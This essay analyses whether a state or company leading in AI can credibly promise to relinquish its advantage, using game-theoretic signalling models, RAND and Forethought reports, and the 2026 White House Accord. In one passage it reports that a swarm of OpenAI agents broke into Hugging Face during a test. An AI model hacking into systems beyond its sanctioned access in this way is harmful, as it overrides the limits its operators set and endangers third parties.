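# Whether a leading AI power can credibly promise to give up its lead once the danger has passed

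## What it means to promise to give up an AI lead

Several plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI put somebody well ahead of everyone else for a while. Their rough reasoning is that developers in a close race all have a motive to skimp on safety, whereas a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down, test its systems properly and perhaps stop others from doing something catastrophic. In some of these plans, the leader gives up its lead once the danger has passed. Emergency power on those terms is an old idea. Romans told the story of Cincinnatus, who gave up the dictatorship and went home to his farm. AI versions include the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for an international project with a temporary monopoly.

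A promise to give up an AI lead is hard to trust because of when it must be kept. The leader makes the promise while it still needs others to supply chips, cooperate, or just not attack its data centres. It has to keep the promise after it has got what it needed, when it is strongest and the others are least able to hold it to its word.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals and keep doing so. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. An *end condition* is the stated event or date at which the leader is to give up its advantage.

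Now let K be what staying dominant is worth to the leader, S what its position is worth after it steps back, and P the cost that others can impose on it for staying. A leader who looks only to its own interest steps back if

S ≥ K − P.

On the day of signing, P may be large, since the others can still sue, impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or go to war. But a growing lead raises K and lowers P, so an inequality that held by a wide margin at the start can fail by the end. Heavier penalties in the agreement do little to solve this power shift problem, because a fine has no effect if the leader can refuse to pay it.

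A leader can also make the promise sincerely and still fail to keep it, because of the type shift problem. K and S are values as particular people judge them, and an election, a coup or a boardroom fight can replace those people before the promise comes due.

A promise to give up a lead "when the danger has passed" requires someone to judge when that is. The leader has the best information for making that judgement, but also the strongest interest in answering "not yet". Anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the danger might not be over by then. If the leader kept its lead past that date for honest safety reasons, outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a leader that never meant to give it up.

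### Four different promises

Talk of a leading AI power "sharing" or "stepping back" can mean quite different things. Suppose one state owns nine tenths of the world's AI computing power.

The leading power could promise *restraint*, which means keeping all its chips but never using them to threaten another state's survival. Because the leader hands nothing over, inspectors have no transfer to verify, and the leader can change its mind within hours.

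Or the leader could send money, medicines and cheap access to its models. This is *benefit sharing*, which makes others richer without changing who holds power. The leader can withdraw much of this too, since it can cut off access to models that run on its own servers.

*Power sharing* means giving others something that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. Examples include chips located in the receiver's country, copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware can run), or a vote that the system needs in order to operate.

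*Relinquishment* is giving up the advantage itself. Afterwards the leader can't do what it could do before, even if it wants to.

The lines between these kinds of promise are blurry. A country with generous access to a model that is good at cyberdefence becomes harder to coerce, so enough benefit sharing also shares a little power. The kinds can be told apart by what happens if the leader changes its mind soon afterwards. Under restraint or benefit sharing, the other countries are more or less back where they started. Under power sharing, they keep some of what they gained, and after relinquishment, the leader has to win its lead again.

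That same test explains why leaders tend to offer restraint and benefits, and their motive need not be bad. A leader that has dismantled its advantage can't respond if the danger comes back, and one that hands out model weights may be spreading the capability it was supposed to contain. Still, offering benefits doesn't resolve a worry about power, and it is easy to confuse benefits with power when the offer is generous.

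### Who asks for a lead, and why

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known cases for a lead in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI and stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a critique of the race to superintelligence, quote the essay's aim of "robust military superiority" and its hope that this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a peer. The coalition would also share AI's benefits with countries that backed it. In the terms above, this is benefit sharing combined with a permanent lead, because an "eternal 1991" has no end condition.

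The American government has asked for much the same thing. In the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The aim of maintaining dominance gives foreign governments little reason to expect the United States to give up its lead.

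By September 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test. Amodei's emphasis had shifted to slowing the growth of capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed doing this in three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei presented this as compatible with keeping the American lead. In *The Race to What?*, a critical newsletter essay, Bauschard (2026) points out that Amodei ties the slowdown to that lead by saying democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

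A lead gives the leading country time to work on safety. If the United States is six months ahead, it can spend up to six months on that work. Doing so shrinks the lead, but only as a side effect, and the leader stops using up its lead before the rival catches up.

The passage Bauschard quotes gives two reasons why a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The first is that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks (the risk that an AI pursues aims its makers didn't intend) that American companies are taking care to prevent. The second is that even if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Once researchers know how to build AI safely and everyone does so, the first reason no longer applies, but the second is as strong as before. Anyone who accepts both therefore has no reason to give up the lead when the safety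 problem is solved. The military reason supports keeping the lead for as long as the rival stays authoritarian and dangerous, and nobody knows how long that will be.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay also argues that a *company* can have reason to lead. Anthropic tries to pull competitors along by showing that careful practice is possible, and Amodei thinks this works better from the front, while conceding that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and the company also delayed its next training run that month. These sacrifices are some evidence of intent, but Anthropic chose when to make each one and how large it would be, and it could stop whenever it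 liked. The embedded evaluators might matter more, because outsiders with access can at least report a broken promise, though that is not the same as preventing one.

#### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint promise by leading developers so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a deliberately light-touch pact of one page. The news-agency report carried in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or closely paraphrases most of its wording. Each company commits to four layers of control:

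- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including that they don't hack into systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The wording published by webindia123 covers how each company should behave while it builds AI, and doesn't mention sharing, limiting or ending a lead. Amodei told reporters afterwards that everyone must work together to win the race and "win safely".

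The Accord's form is more relevant than its content to how a promise to step back might look. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. In the inequality above, P consists of embarrassment plus the threat of future legislation. The September text also had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since set some: an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published roadmap by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It's mildly encouraging that a vague pledge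 acquired deadlines within about ten weeks, but the companies sacrifice little by meeting them, far less than they would by keeping a promise to give up a lead.

### Who "the leader" is

The leader may be a company, the government with jurisdiction over that company, a coalition of governments, or a faction inside any of these. A promise by one doesn't automatically bind another, so attributing a promise to "America" or "Anthropic" can obscure who has to keep it. A government can forbid a company to export technology it pledged to share, and a coalition member can keep running the data centres on its soil after the coalition has pledged to disband its project.

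The faction is the most worrying possibility, for reasons Katzke and Futerman explain. They discuss artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and adopt the assumption of those who want to race for it that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a system with that much power over foreign armies would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home. Courts, legislatures and elections work because no small group can overpower the rest, and a group that could defeat a great power's military could presumably ignore a court order. Racing makes things worse because a project built quickly and in secret gets no public input. They conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

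The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and remained a democracy, which counts against any automatic link between power abroad and power at home. But a nuclear bomb is nearly useless for governing one's own country, whereas AI could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, whose cooperation a government otherwise needs. The nuclear example seems to deserve less weight the more of that work AI can do.

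If Katzke and Futerman are even partly right, the type shift problem gets much worse. Other countries would be relying on a promise from a government that its own citizens might no longer be able to control. Voters and judges are among the few parties who could force a dominant state to keep that promise, and the state's AI lead would weaken them too.

### Whether there would be anything to give up

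All this assumes that someone could gain a large and lasting lead, which is uncertain. The reasons for doubt are rather different for economic and military leads.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when a head start in artificial general intelligence fades and when it becomes lasting dominance. It tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Some versions add a gap in capital. The gaps reinforce one another because better AI makes wider deployment worthwhile, deployment yields experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and frictions that slow investment counteract this feedback.

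In a simplified model, the gap grows through feedback at rate *a* and shrinks through diffusion at rate *b*, so it changes at the net rate *a* − *b*. With continuous compounding, a net rate of 20% a year makes the gap over seven times as large after ten years, while a rate of −20% leaves about a seventh of it. A fairly small difference in the underlying rates therefore separates a temporary lead from a permanent one, and nobody has good measurements of those rates.

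Sytsma's full model behaves similarly. Across thousands of simulated parameter combinations, it produced two robust patterns: either the economies converge, or even a modest initial lead compounds into extreme dominance. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, is enough to produce dominance, but deployment and reinvestment alone can also produce it. The model assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it is better evidence about which mechanisms matter than about how likely dominance is.

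What a leader must promise depends on whether its lead would fade or compound on its own. If the lead would fade, the leader only has to stop defending it, a promise that is fairly believable because keeping it requires little sacrifice. A compounding lead keeps growing even if the leader does nothing, so the leader would have to hand over hardware or capital, or hold back its own growth for years.

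What the United States would have to give up depends on what its lead consists of. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research group Forethought, argues that the American lead over China in AI research is only a few months, and effectively no lead at all if China can steal the models. Parrack argues that the real advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Deployment, which means running AI workers in the economy and the military, scales much better with compute. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If China and an American lab each put half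 a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of seventeen to one.

Parrack wants to show that the United States has room to slow down, but the estimate also helps clarify what a promise to step back would have to cover. If it is right, publishing the weights of the best American model would immediately eliminate the research lead but leave the nine-to-one advantage intact. A pledge to share models could therefore give up much less than it appeared to. The ratio could change, and Parrack considers what would happen if American export controls on chips failed.

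Military dominance is harder to get. Katzke and Futerman say it would require AI to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and to break other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can deter an opponent that would beat it in a full-scale war, because the opponent isn't willing to lose even one major city.

A first strike would have to be almost perfect to disarm a nuclear rival. Suppose the rival has 100 warheads and an AI-assisted strike destroys or intercepts each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To push that below 1%, the attacker needs a success rate of roughly 99.99% per warhead, on the first attempt, against submarines and mobile launchers whose owners have been hiding them for decades and will have their own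 AI to help hide them. This calculation assumes that the outcomes for each warhead are independent. An attack that disabled the rival's command system would stop all the warheads at once, and is probably the most promising route to a decisive advantage. But the attacker would need to be very confident that the attack had worked, and couldn't test it realistically beforehand.

Bauschard doubts that having the best model is enough to give a country a military lead. To build and use drones, a country still has to find the minerals, run the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the war. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more of its factories and vehicles. Bauschard thinks that a lead matters only where it is a specific capability the other side can't counter, and that the next release may erase it. This is a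 good reply to people who judge military power by model rankings. It is weaker against Parrack's seventeen-to-one case, where the advantage lies in how much AI a country can put to work, though that country would still need factories.

If the sceptics are right, promises to step back are easier to believe and matter less. A rival with a working nuclear deterrent keeps P high whatever happens in AI, so the leader has good reason to keep its promise and less to give up. If the sceptics are wrong, P falls towards zero and the rival has to rely almost entirely on the promise.

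Rivals can't wait to see whether the leader keeps its promise. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later, and an intelligence explosion is generally resistant to intervention once it is under way. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a state that expected to lose its deterrent might rationally attack the leader's data centres and chip plants before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. They propose a verified agreement not to race, which would leave no lead to give up. A leader that goes ahead anyway needs its rivals to believe its promise long before they can see it being kept, so in the meantime it has to do something that a leader planning to break its word wouldn't be willing to do.

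## An American promise not to exploit AI dominance: what a signalling model shows

Political scientists have long studied how a state can make its word believable, mostly by looking at threats of war. Patell and Guest (2026) apply these scholars' methods to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They suppose that the United States government is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival such as China is thinking of attacking before that happens. They ask how the United States could convince the rival that it would never use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival, which they call *trampling*. The United States would keep the advantage under this promise.

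Focusing on the government makes sense even though companies are building the AI, because the government can buy what it wants from them. Foreign officials may also assume that the two work closely together even if they don't. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

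Restraint is meant to serve the United States' own interests, not to do the rival a favour. A preventive war would badly hurt the United States even if it won, and during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the capacity to win.

### Why a growing power struggles to reassure its rivals

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there is nearly always a bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may have secrets about their strength or determination, and reasons to lie about them. Or they may find a bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it. This commitment problem can cause a war even when both governments fully know each other's strength and aims.

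Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at 90% of this year's. All the prizes together are worth 10 today. If the states fight, the winner takes every prize from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The rival has a 50% chance of winning this year, but the leader is growing fast, so from next year the rival's chance will be only 10%.

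Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the rival. If it waits, the leader can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year the leader can push the rival down to what it would get by fighting then, 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1, so the rival attacks. A permanent equal split would have been worth 5 to each, more than either expects from the war, but both know that the leader will be able to demand more next year.

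In general, let p₁ and p₂ be the leader's chances of winning a war before and after its rise, δ the weight that states put on next year relative to this one, and c_B the rival's cost of fighting. In Fearon's model the rival attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Here the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 and the right side is 0.01. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 45% and stayed there, waiting could be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so the rival wouldn't attack.

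In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and some fights over strategic territory. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force grows in a single period by more than a war would destroy. In the example above, the leader can secure 4 by fighting this year and 8 by fighting next year. That 8 is worth 7.2 today, so the shift is 3.2, whereas war would destroy only 2. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, which is why an intelligence explosion is so worrying from this point of view.

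The rival in Fearon's model attacks because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. In Fearon's example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over the country if it dominated the oil market. Similarly, German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't, but such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

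Restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, rules out only the worst outcome, which seriously limits what it can achieve. Even if China fully believed that the United States would never threaten its survival, it could still expect worse terms on trade, territory and technology once the United States was far ahead.

Fearon also noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. This is much closer to relinquishing a lead than to showing restraint in using it. The European powers used to call it "compensation". When one of them gained territory, the others expected to gain something too, and sometimes the winner let them.

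### The game

Patell and Guest model the American promise as a game between the United States and a single rival. It has four steps:

1. Chance makes the American government either *restrained* or *aggressive*. The government knows which it is, while the rival knows only the probability of each.
2. The United States sends a signal of size m, for example by making a promise that would be expensive to break.
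3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it does, the game ends and each side loses c, the cost of an early war.
4. If the rival hasn't attacked, the United States gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

If the United States exploits its advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c. An aggressive US government gains V_D, its value for dominance, from doing so, while a restrained one gains nothing. If the United States holds back, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal.

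Nobody has measured these quantities, so for illustration let c = 20 and V_D = V_B = 100, which makes being trampled five times as bad for the rival as an early war.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to put a cost behind their words. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs, by spending something now. In his model of threats, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this distinction mixes up when a state pays with whether the payment depends on what it does. Separating the two gives four kinds of cost:

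- *Tied hands*: the state pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public promise works this way if voters or allies will punish a leader who breaks it.
- *Sunk costs*: the state pays now and never gets the money back. Mobilizing troops is the usual example, though it also changes the state's chance of winning a war.
- *Installment costs*: the state pays later whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad.
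- *Reducible costs*: the state pays now, but recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its word. Bomb shelters work like this for a state that threatens war, because they reduce its losses if it goes on to fight.

In the table, θ is 1 for an aggressive American government and 0 for a restrained one. The entries are payoffs to the United States.

| Signal | Rival attacks early | United States exploits its advantage | United States holds back |
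|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −c | θV_D − m | 0 |
| Sunk costs | −c − m | θV_D − m | −m |
| Installment costs | −c | θV_D − m | −m |
| Reducible costs | −c − m | θV_D − m | 0 |

The game can be solved by working backwards from the last step. With tied hands, an aggressive government gains V_D − m from breaking its promise and zero from keeping it, so it holds back only if m ≥ V_D. In the example, a penalty of 60 would leave it a profit of 40, and a penalty of 100 is just enough to remove the profit. Knowing this, the rival can leave the United States alone if the penalty is at least 100, and attack if the United States refuses such a penalty.

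Both kinds of government make the promise in this case, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces. It doesn't need to know, because the penalty deters both kinds from breaking the promise. An aggressive government has no reason to give itself away by refusing, because the rival would then attack and the government would lose 20. If it promises, it can still hold back later and get zero.

Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive government may worry that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will catch up and become dangerous. If the harm from that risk, r, is at least 20 and the penalty is at least 120, the government would rather fight now than make the promise. Refusing to promise would then reveal its intentions, but the rival would learn them only through war.

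Sunk costs do much worse. Once the United States has spent the money, an aggressive government compares V_D − m if it exploits its advantage with −m if it doesn't. The m cancels out, so it exploits its advantage however much it has spent. Sunk costs could then help only by revealing which kind of government is paying, and they fail at this too. A restrained government will pay up to 20 to avoid a war that would cost 20. An aggressive government will pay up to 120, because it avoids the war and also gains 100 from dominance. It can therefore match any payment that a restrained government would make.

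Reassurance differs from the standard case, in which a state wants others to believe a threat. A state that is willing to fight gains more from having its threat believed than one that is bluffing, so spending money can be informative. With reassurance, a dangerous state gains more from being believed than a safe one. By this reasoning, the commercial sacrifices that Anthropic points to and its delayed training run would be weak evidence if they only cost money. Slowing down is somewhat different because it reduces the lead as well as the company's income.

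Installment costs fail for the same reason as sunk costs. A government that plans to exploit its advantage will readily agree to bear a series of future costs if the agreement prevents a war. Quek adds that the government might also stop bearing them, so it would need a further commitment to make the installments themselves believable.

With reducible costs, the condition m ≥ V_D applies again, so the deposit must be worth at least as much to an aggressive government as dominance would be. Reducible costs have a practical advantage over tied hands because the United States has already handed over the money, so nobody has to punish it later. But it is hard to think of a deposit this large that Congress would approve.

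Quek tested how people react to the four signals in experiments with 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X was threatening war over territory that Country Z occupied. The cost of X's signal was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable when set at 10, but only reducible costs did so at 2. This is mildly encouraging for proposals based on deposits, but it is limited evidence about reassurance because the participants were judging threats.

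### How much reassurance is enough

The rival doesn't have to be certain that the United States will hold back. Let q be the probability that the United States gains a decisive advantage and exploits it. Waiting costs the rival qV_B on average and attacking costs it c, so it attacks only if

q > c/V_B,

which is 20% in the example.

This makes the problem look more manageable. Patell and Guest stress that a rival may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would want to use it against others. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance of an American advantage and a 50% chance that the United States would exploit it. The combined chance, q, is then 30%, and the rival attacks. If measures persuade it that the chance of exploitation is only 25%, q falls to 15% and it waits. The United States has prevented a war even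 though the rival still thinks it faces roughly a one-in-seven chance of disaster.

The rival may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until it catches up.

But the threshold depends heavily on the form an early attack would take. A nuclear war might be almost as bad for the rival as being trampled, so c/V_B would be close to 1 and the rival would tolerate a lot of risk. If the attack only sabotaged some data centres, c might be just 2, which would lower the threshold to 2%. Cutting q from 30% to 15% would then make no difference. Sabotage might only delay the American project, so it would benefit the rival less than the attack in the game, which always stops the project. Still, reassurance good enough to prevent a major war may do little to prevent cyberattacks, which could escalate.

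### Penalties that lose their force

The condition m ≥ V_D corresponds to the inequality S ≥ K − P, with m in place of P and V_D in place of K − S. Whether it holds depends on how large the penalty m will be when the United States is tempted to break its promise. The power shift problem is that the AI advantage itself may reduce m.

A public promise relies on somebody to punish the government for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish each other by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. A fine that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

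If the United States expects to escape three quarters of any penalty it has agreed to, the nominal penalty has to be 400 instead of 100 to deter an aggressive government. No nominal penalty is large enough to deter such a government if it expects to escape all of it.

Breaking the promise would probably still carry some penalty after the shift in power. A government might prefer being admired for curing diseases to ruling the world by force, and it would lose that chance if it subjugated its rivals. Patell and Guest think this alone is unlikely to be enough. They also make more speculative proposals for penalties or barriers meant to outlast the shift, including escrow held abroad, weapons that fire only in defence, automatic degradation of key systems after a first strike, and AI that refuses to violate sovereignty.

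### Governments that change their minds

Most signalling models assume that a state's aims stay fixed. But the American government could be restrained when it makes its promise and aggressive when it gains the advantage. Patell and Guest let p be the chance of such a change. If the rival is initially certain that the government is restrained, it waits only if p ≤ c/V_B, or 20% with the numbers above.

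If the rival is uncertain from the start, the two risks combine. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the government is already aggressive and a 15% chance that a restrained government will become aggressive. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%, which is enough to provoke an attack, although neither risk would have been enough alone.

This calculation applies when the rival relies on the government's good character, or when the penalty was set to deter only the current government. If the penalty is large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might take power, a change of government doesn't make the promise less credible. But nobody knows who might take power, or how much that person would value dominance.

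A rival might also suspect that power will change the people who hold it. Nobody has run an experiment on leaders with decisive advantages, but economists have studied how reluctant people are to give up much smaller amounts of authority.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". Each pair had to choose one of many projects that looked identical, and the best project for the principal was different from the best one for the agent. Each player chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of finding out what all the projects were worth. More effort cost more money. The principal started with the right to choose the project, but could hand it to the agent before either player chose an effort level.

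Handing over the decision gave the agent a reason to work harder, since the agent could then pick the project it liked best. In some versions of the game this project also paid the principal well, so a principal who only wanted to maximise earnings should have delegated. Principals did so only about 40% of the time. Delegating would have been profitable in a clear majority of cases given what the principals themselves expected their agents to do, so undue pessimism about the agents doesn't explain the low rate.

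Fehr and colleagues think people dislike being overruled. Some principals delegated, learned which project they wanted, and then saw the agent choose a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had received the same payoff without learning what they had missed. Principals also delegated more in a version where the agent could never overrule them, even though delegating was less profitable there. Regret is another possible explanation, because an overruled principal can see what keeping control would have brought.

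Authority also affected how hard players worked. Those in control worked harder than was profitable, while 30–50% of those without control made no effort, although a little would nearly always have been profitable.

People may also value decision rights for their own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method for measuring this value separately from the practical benefits of being in charge. They found that the large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond those benefits.

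This need not mean that most people are hungry for power. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, report experiments in France and Japan designed to distinguish the desire for power from the desires for independence and self-reliance. In both countries, self-reliance was the only significant motive. If this is also true of political leaders, there is more reason to expect them to use a lead with restraint than to give it up. A president who mainly wants to rely on American judgement may have no wish to dominate others, but could still refuse to let them make decisions about dangerous AI.

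The 40% figure comes from a laboratory setting in which principals who handed over a decision did so for modest stakes and got it back in the next round, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often governments would give up power. A government would be giving up something important, possibly for good, after advice from many people with different interests. Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* also found that the extra value people put on a decision depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether the decision concerns gains or losses, so the laboratory results can't simply be scaled up.

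The experiments give some reason to think that K, the value of staying dominant, includes more than money and security. The reaction to being overruled is a small example of people becoming less willing to share authority after they have tried it. A leader might sincerely expect stepping back to be easy and be wrong.

### Congress, secret programmes and appointments

Patell and Guest propose several changes that the United States could make without new technology. Diplomacy is the easiest, but a state gives up nothing by offering diplomatic assurances. In Fearon's bargaining model, such announcements have no effect on the chance of war, because a state will announce whatever gets it the best response. Regular talks may still help show when reassurance is failing. They can also give the rival fresh evidence about American aims, which helps a little with the type shift problem.

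The more substantial proposals concern who inside the American government could stop an attack. Under the Constitution, only Congress can formally declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires a president who does this to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. Administrations have argued that the 2011 air campaign in Libya wasn't "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria weren't war in the constitutional sense.

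A 60-day limit is little use against an AI-enabled first strike, which might be over in an afternoon. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress *before* using force against a foreign state. Such a law would need careful drafting. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which Congress never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A quick attack by autonomous systems might fall outside that definition on both counts.

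Covert action raises a similar difficulty. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of senior members of Congress, or can inform the committees only afterwards, "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that phrase means. Patell and Guest suggest replacing it with a fixed period, and requiring the president to notify more committees when an operation could amount to a use of force.

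New AI-designed weapons would probably belong to special access programmes, which the Pentagon uses to protect its most sensitive military technology. For some of these, the defence secretary can waive normal reporting and inform only a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest would end such waivers for weapons derived from AI, and have the Pentagon declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. They would also involve the official in charge of defence policy in talks with rivals. But a government that suddenly writes rules for AI superweapons may seem to be about to acquire them.

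Appointing military and political leaders with a record of restraint might also help, but this measure is the most vulnerable to the type shift problem. Foreign governments may not know the leaders' records, which were established when the United States had no decisive advantage. The next president can also replace the appointees.

None of these measures is likely to produce a penalty anywhere near V_D. They probably help mainly by reducing q, because they make it harder for one aggressive person to act. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a president would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that Congress would agree. If those chances are independent and the president needs its approval, the risk falls to 15%, below the threshold of 20%.

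Independence is a generous assumption, however, because the same election could bring in both an aggressive president and a supportive Congress. Congress can also repeal its own restrictions. Katzke and Futerman's worry about power at home applies too, since a president with a decisive advantage might not feel obliged to seek Congress's approval. These reforms seem most useful if Congress makes them early, and they would do more to reassure a rival that is unsure about American intentions than one that expects the worst.

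### Mazarr's case for mutual restraint

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay published by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI in February 2026, Mazarr calls for both countries to promise restraint. The essay responds to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close.

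Mazarr thinks this threat is neither believable nor safe. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry. Intelligence about the other side's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which an attack would become necessary. Each government would watch the other nervously for signs that this point had been reached, and could easily misread them.

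Instead, the two governments would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for these promises to work alone. The plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", therefore adds better intelligence, continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience includes dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to keep working through disruptions.

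Resilience matters because a promise is easier to believe when there is less to gain from breaking it. If China can withstand an AI-enabled attack and retaliate, V_D is smaller, and a smaller penalty is enough to deter the United States from breaking its promise. The nuclear peace of the Cold War similarly rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. But resilience has to be mutual. If only the United States protected its data centres, it would weaken China's ability to stop it without giving China any new protection, and China would have to rely even more on the American promise.

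Mazarr's plan also depends on gradual progress. Mazarr predicts that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with some fields advancing well before others. In Powell's terms, power would shift slowly enough for the two sides to keep bargaining. This assumption looked safer in February 2026 than by that autumn, when AI was already speeding up its own development. As Bauschard argues, the need to build factories and equipment may still slow the military effects. If so, mutual restraint could work even while AI models improve very quickly.

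### What changes if the promise is to give up the lead

In Patell and Guest's game, a restrained government gets zero whether it exploits its advantage or holds back. It loses nothing by keeping its promise, so only an aggressive government needs deterring. But even a restrained government that gave up its lead would lose its insurance in case the danger returns, and some of its ability to protect its allies. If the results of the authority experiments apply here, it may also dislike losing control.

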